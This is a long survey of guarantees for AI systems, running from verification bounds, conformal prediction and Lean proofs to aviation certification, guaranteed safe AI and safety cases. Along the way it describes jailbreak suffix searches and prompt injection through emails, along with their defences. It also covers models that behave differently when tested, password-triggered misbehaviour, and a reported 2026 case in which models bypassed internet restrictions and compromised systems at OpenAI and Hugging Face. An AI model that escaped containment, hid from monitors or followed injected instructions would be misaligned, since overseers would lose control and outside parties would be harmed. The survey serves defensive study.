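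With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64. In the trained models, attention puts most of its weight on the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore group the inputs by a few features, such as the largest number and the last one, and use the worst case for everything else. Three such features give only 262,144 groups. The resulting lower bound is valid but below the real accuracy, because the worst case in a group may be rare or impossible.

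*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as writing a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still true but probably useless. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model better gave tighter bounds.

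The main obstacle was "structureless errors", the noise-like remainder left after the explanation has accounted for most of a weight matrix. Suppose the remainder contributes 1,000 terms of size 0.01 with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.3, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 10. These allowances compound from one step of the calculation to the next, so the problem should get worse in deeper models.

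Later work has stayed with small networks. In 2024, Wilson Wu and co-authors studied networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof took 30% of the time needed to test every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case allowances with estimates for the typical case, which would make the bounds much tighter but no longer proven.

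All these tasks, like decoding, have a finite list of inputs and a known right answer for each. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how a model answers open questions, and even with one, there would be no formula for the right answer to compare it with.

### Generalization bounds for next-token prediction

The training bounds for neural decoders were vacuous, and language models have far more weights. They also train on far more data, and researchers can compress them. If C bits are enough to describe a trained model, it is one of at most 2^C models, and the union bound gives a limit on the gap between its true and training error rates:

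√[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)]

The number of independent training samples is m, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages often used with GPT-2, has about 8 million documents. For the gap to be at most 0.1 with documents as samples, the description of the model must fit into about 29 kilobytes, whereas the weights of the smallest GPT-2 take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors shortened the description by training only a small number of values that determine the changes to all the weights. They proved that their model's average loss on new documents was at most about 12.1 bits per token. The bound was not vacuous, because guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits. It is still loose, since an ordinarily trained GPT-2 of that size has a loss between 4 and 5 bits.

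In 2024, Lotfi and co-authors used tokens instead of documents as samples. The tokens of a text are not independent, so they replaced the usual inequality with one for martingales, which allows each sample to depend on the earlier ones. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so the same formula allows about 32 megabytes, or two bits per weight, for a gap of 0.1. This extended the bounds to models that people use, including LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. However, the new bound is narrower, because it averages over the tokens that could have followed the contexts in the training data and so does not cover new contexts.

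Marc Finzi and co-authors added in a 2025 paper that the gap should shrink as models grow, if developers increase data and model size together. The number of weights per training token then stays constant, the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights reduces the model's accuracy less.

These results partly explain why large models work on new text, but they are weak reliability guarantees. They bound the average loss on text like the training data, whereas developers usually train the model further on conversations, and users write other kinds of prompts. Average loss is also a poor measure of harm. It hardly changes if a model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of a million, and a model could even achieve a very low loss by predicting harmful text accurately.

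### Factual claims with a conformal guarantee

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to the accuracy of long answers. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a cutoff.

To choose the cutoff, people first check the claims in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the developer records the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these values. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claim. For example, if the cutoff is 0.7 and a short biography contains claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the user sees only the first three.

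This guarantee is a theorem, and it holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though the method then deletes more text. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains nothing false. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, the method still kept most of the original text at guarantees of 80% to 90%.

As with all conformal guarantees, the probability is an average, so a method that achieves 90% overall could do much worse on obscure people than on famous ones. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this later in 2024 with a version that adjusts the guarantee to the topic. Guaranteeing at most one faulty answer in a million would also require people to check about a million answers first.

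### Smoothing and erasure for text

Conformal guarantees assume that nobody chooses the questions to cause errors. In 2023, Andy Zou and co-authors showed that an automated search can find strings of odd-looking tokens that make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. Someone who searches for such strings is not drawing prompts from the calibration distribution. A worst-case guarantee would be useful here, like that of a code that corrects any three bit flips, including three chosen by an attacker.

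Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but a program can hide words at random. Jiehang Zeng and co-authors did this for text classifiers in 2021, building on a method for images. Suppose a text has 100 words and the classifier sees a random 10 of them in each run. If an attacker replaces five words, the chance that a run includes at least one of them is

1 − (90/100)(89/99)(88/98)(87/97)(86/96) = 0.416

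The share of runs in which the classifier returns its usual answer can therefore fall by at most 0.416. If that share was above 0.916, the answer still has a majority, whatever the five new words are. The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise the topic from a tenth of the text. Zeng and co-authors certified more than half of the texts in a collection of news articles against any change of five words. For a collection of film reviews, which are shorter and harder to classify, they could certify more than half only against changes of two words.

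A related method protects the filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and co-authors proposed running the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejecting the prompt if the filter flags any of them. For an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the filter checks the full prompt and the 20 versions made by erasing between 1 and 20 tokens from its end. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the prompt is rejected if the filter flags the original. The proof needs no assumption about the filter. With LLaMA 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered over 90% of the harmful requests in their tests.

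If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a request of 100 tokens, the program has to check about 3 × 10²² versions. Checking more versions also causes more false alarms on harmless prompts. Neither method covers an attacker who rephrases the whole request, because that changes too many tokens.

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model complied. Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This assumption held for the strings its designers tested, but it is an empirical finding, and an attacker could look for strings that tolerate such changes.

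### Estimating rare outputs

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards. Counting failures in the tests cannot establish reliability at that scale, because 10,000 prompts without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

In 2025, Erik Jones and co-authors proposed a forecast that gets more information from each prompt by estimating the probability p that the model would misbehave, rather than recording only whether it did. For most prompts p is extremely small, but it varies enormously, and the largest values determine the risk in use. Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to predict rare floods, suggests how the largest p should grow with the number of prompts. For small s, the share of prompts with −ln p below s is roughly proportional to a power of s. The developer fits this relationship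 to the largest values of p in the test and extrapolates to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has p = 2 × 10⁻⁹, so that −ln p is 20. If the fitted power is 5, a thousand times as many prompts should divide the smallest −ln p by 1000^(1/5), or about 4. The riskiest of a million prompts would then have p = 0.007. If the power were 4, the forecast would be 0.028, so a modest error in the fitted power changes the forecast fourfold.

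Jones and co-authors tested such forecasts on several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals, and found them useful for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the original test. However, no theorem guarantees that the line continues beyond the measured range. Such extrapolation can fail for the Gross code, because a few small sets of faults dominate its error rate only at very low noise. A language model could likewise have a rare kind of prompt, absent from the test, whose tail differs from the one measured.

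The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, has studied a more precisely defined version of the problem, which is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output given an exact distribution of inputs. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods for doing this on transformers with one to four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as determined with 4 billion runs, and then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

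One group of methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to make the target token more likely. The other group fitted a simple distribution to the numbers inside the network and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. Neither gives a proven upper limit. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a sample can miss an important input without any sign of the error, as with the decoder that fails on one pattern of two flips. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its tail.

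Wu and Hilton were nevertheless interested in the second group because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the output. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain 20-character password. A search would almost certainly not find the password, but an analysis of the network's internal values might show that some input causes the misbehavior.

### Programs and proofs that a machine can check

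For some tasks, the guarantee can apply to the output instead of the model. A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check the proof. Lean does this with a small, carefully examined part of its code. The guarantee doesn't depend on how reliable the model is, because a worse model only causes more rejections. The same is true of a decoder whose output must pass a distance test.

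*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) applies this to kernels, the small programs that thousands of threads run simultaneously on a graphics processor. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 each received 30 problems from a public benchmark. For each problem, they had to write a kernel, prove that it computes the same function as a reference program, and prove that its threads do not interfere with one another. Opus 5 produced an equivalent kernel for every problem, but neither model proved thread safety for every kernel. Opus 5 completed both proofs for about twice as many kernels as GPT-5. It took 102 rounds and about nine hours on one workstation, while GPT-5 took 131 rounds and 14 hours.

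All 30 problems came from the part of the benchmark that the tools can translate, so the results do not show how often the method would work on arbitrary kernels. Success also depends on the language used. In a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and co-authors, with more than 12,000 specifications, models available at the time produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, but only 27% in Lean.

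The same approach works in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and in 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of six, also with Lean proofs. Lean checks the proofs, so a reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust the model. By contrast, the gold-medal answers that the olympiad's coordinators graded in 2025 were in ordinary language, so confidence in their correctness depends on human judgement.

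A proof in Lean establishes only the formal statement, which may not be what the user meant. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similar problems arise in mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a theorem that uses subtraction carelessly can be false or trivially true as a result. If the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, any conclusion follows. In 2024, people translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof.

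When a model does the translation, somebody has to check it, and Lean cannot do so because the original is in ordinary language. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to detect formal statements that are not equivalent to a reference version. In tests with a single deliberate change to each statement, the detector could also locate the change without being trained to. Such a detector can catch many mistakes, but it is also a learned component, and the evidence for its accuracy is statistical. The user still has to make the last check by reading the final statement, and a specification for a large program can be long and hard to read.

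Most requests to a language model have no formal specification. Proving that an answer is harmless would require a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, but harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. Developers usually have another model or a group of people judge the answers instead. A guarantee then applies only to the judge's verdicts. Tests may show that the judge flags at most one answer in 100,000, but if the judge always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

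### Agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to run programs, send messages or edit files, and then reads the results. Like a controller, it influences its own later inputs.

Adding up the guarantees for single steps therefore does not give a guarantee for the whole task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step in situations like those in the test. If every situation in a 100-step task were like those, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the test did not include, such as a half-deleted folder. If the agent then errs at every remaining step, the average rises to 4.9. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that systems trained to imitate an expert can have this problem, and that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

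Engineers can use equations for a machine to prove that a controller keeps its state within a safe region. An agent's surroundings include websites, other programs and people, for which nobody has such equations. A tester can instead treat each complete task as one trial. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks with no serious failure, its rate of serious failure per task is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound accounts for everything that happens within a task, but it applies to later tasks only if they come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if the websites change, if other people adapt to the agent, or if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

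Checks on actions work better when the property is simple enough to define. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors presented CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a written policy, such as sending a private file to an address found in an incoming email.

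An agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of office work and similar errands, compared with 84% without the protection. The guarantee holds even if neither model resists the attack. It covers only the data flows that the policy describes, and an attacker can still influence the answer's content, for example by putting false information into an email that the user asked the agent to summarise.

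## Guarantees for whole systems: aviation rules and proposals for provably safe AI

An aircraft contains thousands of parts, some with strong guarantees and some with none, but passengers need the whole aircraft to be safe. Engineers often combine the evidence about the parts in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. Any one of the failures below an OR gate is enough to cause the failure above it, while an AND gate requires all the failures below it to happen together.

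### Shared causes

The failure probability at an OR gate is at most the sum of the probabilities of its inputs. This union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. At an AND gate, engineers multiply the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic rule for redundancy. If two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Without independence, the joint failure rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1/n, so the second component may add no protection.

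Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, and it overlooks an obstacle only if both sensors miss it. Each sensor misses one obstacle in 10,000, so multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss in 100 million. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls during 1% of the encounters. Each sensor then misses 1% of the obstacles in rain. Even if the sensors fail independently while it rains, both miss the obstacle in one of every 10,000 rainy encounters. That is one encounter in a million overall, a hundred times the rate from multiplication.

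Let p be the probability that a sensor misses an obstacle in particular conditions, the same for both sensors. The joint miss rate is the average of p², which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. Multiplying the overall rates omits the variance, so it gives the right answer only if no conditions are harder than others. A cause that disables both sensors at once is worse. If fog blinds them both in one encounter in 100,000, the joint rate cannot fall below that, however well the sensors work in clear air.

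Two copies of the same network are an extreme case of correlated failure, because they make the same mistake on the same input. A car designer has no equivalent of the interleaver, which spreads a burst of bit flips across several codewords.

### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines proofs instead of probabilities. Each component has a contract, which pairs an assumption about its inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The contracts fit together only if each component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption.

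In a simple example, a camera network estimates how far a vehicle is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers by this estimate. The vehicle behaves like the one-state machine in the section on controllers, with next state 2x + u, where the action u is −1.5 times the estimate. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, the deviation converges to within 0.3 metres. If the engineer can guarantee the camera's accuracy only to 0.15 metres, the camera's contract does not meet the assumption in the controller's contract, even though both contracts are true. Repeating the controller's calculation with 0.15 metres guarantees only that the deviation converges to within 0.45 metres.

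The camera's contract also has an assumption, for example that the vehicle is within 5 metres of the centre, where the camera can see the lane markings. The controller must keep the vehicle there, so each contract depends on the other. Circular reasoning of this kind can fail to prove anything, just as two people who each promise to pay once the other has paid can both keep their promises without either paying.

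The vehicle example avoids this problem because each guarantee applies to a later moment than the assumption it relies on. If the vehicle starts within 5 metres, the first estimate is accurate, so the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 2.65 metres. The vehicle is then still in range when the camera takes the next image, and the same argument applies at every later step.

If the camera's guarantee is only statistical, the probability of failure adds up over successive images. To limit it to 10⁻⁹ per hour at 20 images a second, an engineer would have to show that the network exceeds its error limit at most once in 7 × 10¹³ images.

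Many learned components, such as pedestrian detectors, have no exact specification that could serve as a contract. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "no collisions" can still be defined exactly for the whole vehicle. They describe proposals by Sanjit Seshia and co-authors for automatically inferring how to divide such a system into components and which contracts those components need.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

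Aviation authorities require that each catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The number comes from old accident statistics. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

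The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. They require engineers to look for single events that could cause several failures at once, such as a burst tyre that could cut two hydraulic lines running side by side.

Software fails when an input triggers a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out, and testing cannot establish failure rates near 10⁻⁹. Authorities therefore approve software on evidence of how its developers wrote and checked it. The main standard, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to requirements, and they must thoroughly test every decision in the program. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some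 of the tests.

An aircraft's fault tree normally contains no measured failure probability for its software. The 10⁻⁹ target applies to the numerical analysis of hardware failures, while the software process is meant to make mistakes rare enough to leave out of the calculation. A decoder with a proven block error rate therefore has a numerical guarantee that approved flight software usually lacks.

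### Rules for learned components in aircraft

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and predicting optimal flight paths as reasons for using machine learning in aircraft, because conventional engineering cannot readily solve these problems.

The usual evidence for certifying software reveals little about a neural network. The program that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few test inputs can execute every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. SAE International's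 *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) records their joint statement to that effect.

EASA's guidance, last updated in 2024, adds a process called learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the data represent them, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The developer must also provide evidence that the component performs well on new data and that small input changes have limited effects. The developer then checks the network again on the hardware that will run it. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

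The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Evidence collected before a flight can still apply to a fixed network during it, but if the weights keep changing, the aircraft soon runs a function that nobody has tested. The roadmap recommends starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones.

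SAE and EUROCAE are also writing a detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

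ForMuLA, a 2023 study by EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, examined how formal methods could supply some of the evidence. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from measurements of its condition. Engineers specified that small disturbances in the measurements may change the estimate only by a limited amount, and that the estimated life must not increase when the signs of wear increase. Verification tools can check both properties over regions of inputs, and the study related such checks to the objectives in EASA's guidance.

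Neither property shows that the estimates are accurate, so the developer still needs to check them against data from real bearings. Even full compliance with the new guidance would not give an engineer a failure probability like 10⁻⁹ to enter in a fault tree. For the most critical functions, a designer would probably also need a proven backup that can take over from the network.

### World model, specification and verifier

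Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for whole AI systems, including future ones that act with little supervision. They argue that testing cannot provide such guarantees. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

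The guaranteed safe AI proposal adds a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

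Network verifiers need no world model because their specifications concern only the network's inputs and outputs. They can prove that a car's network outputs a brake command whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within 20 metres. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the brakes, the road and how the obstacle moves, so a proof about collisions needs a model of all three.

The paper ranks versions of each of the three parts from weak to strong. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete formal account of everything people want. Verification ranges from improvised tests to a proof that a person can read. For a strong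 guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least a known limit on how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has left unchecked.

For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and other road users, partly with probabilities learned from data. Monitors would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still held. If any failed, a backup system would take over, which would have fewer rules to satisfy and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

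Proving anything about the AI itself may be too hard. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still described neural network verification as an open problem. The proposal allows the verifier to check each output instead, as a proof assistant does with code written by a language model. AI could also do much of the work of finding proofs, since a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious version in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, designers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal tampering. They would then assemble larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs, which are easier to verify. An AI would write these programs directly or extract them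 from a trained network.

Tegmark and Omohundro include the hardware because attackers have exploited its physical properties to break into formally verified systems. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there. Error-correcting memory helps, but it typically corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, so an attacker who can flip three in the same word may get past it.

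### Modelling people and the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to a machine or a person requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. He considers both unobtainable for the dangers that matter most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in the human body. Rechecking a proof about a physical device also requires inspecting the device, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can recheck a proof about it.

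Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be learned by observation. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

One response is to choose narrower properties. Tegmark and Omohundro propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body. However, the proof does not show that the list is complete, so the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

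Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative models of people. Such a model contains a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier must prove that the system meets its specification for every behaviour in the set. This approach can be sound without any understanding of psychology, but a large set can make the system useless.

Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and must be able to stop before any pedestrian could step into its path. If the model assumes pedestrians can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, someone standing 1 metre from the path could reach it in a third of a second. To stop within that time, the car can travel at no more than about 6 kilometres per hour. Assuming that pedestrians never exceed 1.5 metres per second doubles the permitted speed, but then the proof does not cover anyone who runs.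 Most drivers pass pedestrians much faster than this because they expect pedestrians to stay on the pavement, an assumption that only observation can support.

The guarantee can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues obtain a success probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 20 steps a second, this lower bound is 93% for one hour. The formula is correct, but a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁴, and someone would have to justify that value.

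They also argue, more generally, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model, so accurate models should be possible wherever such an AI is dangerous. This reply seems weak, because a successful plan requires predicting the results of one course of action, while a safety proof must cover every action the AI might take. They add that all approaches to AI safety rest on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can monitor or test only the assumptions they know about, but it does not make those assumptions easier to justify.

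### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does.

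ARIA has since cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for training the specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

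The main product will be an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. The agents could use certificates such as Lyapunov functions. For applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The agency dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but the existing projects will be completed. One of them is about pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 professionals before building mathematical models.

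Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start because verified software has already succeeded there. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But verification was laborious. The version of seL4 verified in 2009 needed a proof of about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code. Ammann hopes that AI can make such proofs practical for much larger systems.

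The change of subject also avoids much of Dickson's objection. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program needs a model of the hardware and the attacker but not of a human body or a crowd. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and says it still believes in the original vision. But with fewer physical applications, the programme will provide less evidence about whether the approach works outside software.

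Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. An organisation that receives a proof from someone else also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the version of the system it is buying.

### Safety cases

Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries also use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones and supports each with a proof or with weaker evidence, such as a test result, an inspection or an expert judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems be able to explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling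 Arguments* (2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for AI.

A proof in a safety case cannot make up for doubtful assumptions. Suppose a proof limits a failure probability to 10⁻⁹, and engineers are 99% sure that its assumptions hold. If the system could always fail when the assumptions are false, the overall limit is about 1%. Lowering the proven limit to 10⁻¹² would barely change the overall limit, but better evidence for the assumptions could reduce it a great deal.

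OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

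According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps. They should also keep records that no agent can alter and use monitors that automatically pause a run before a harmful action. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to a model's later deployment.

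Like the aviation software standard, these guidelines mostly specify a process and do not set a failure rate. Decades of flights with approved software are evidence that the aviation process works, but AI developers have no comparable record for the models they are training now.

In July 2026, models bypassed restrictions on internet access during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An argument that the models could not harm outsiders because they were isolated would have been logically valid but based on a false assumption.

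OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone. The company reports that it has introduced safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access, and uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment.

In a fault tree, these layers sit under an AND gate, so the protection fails only if every layer fails. If alignment, containment and monitoring each failed in 1% of dangerous situations, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one dangerous situation in a million. But the skills that let a model escape from its test environment may also help it hide from a monitor, so the failures could have a shared cause. A model, unlike rain, might also look for situations in which several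 protections fail together.

Outside organisations have started to examine some of OpenAI's claims. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether strong tests can provoke subversion. It will also assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The absence of recorded attempts is good evidence only if monitors would have noticed one, so the claim about internal use can't be stronger than the claim about detection.
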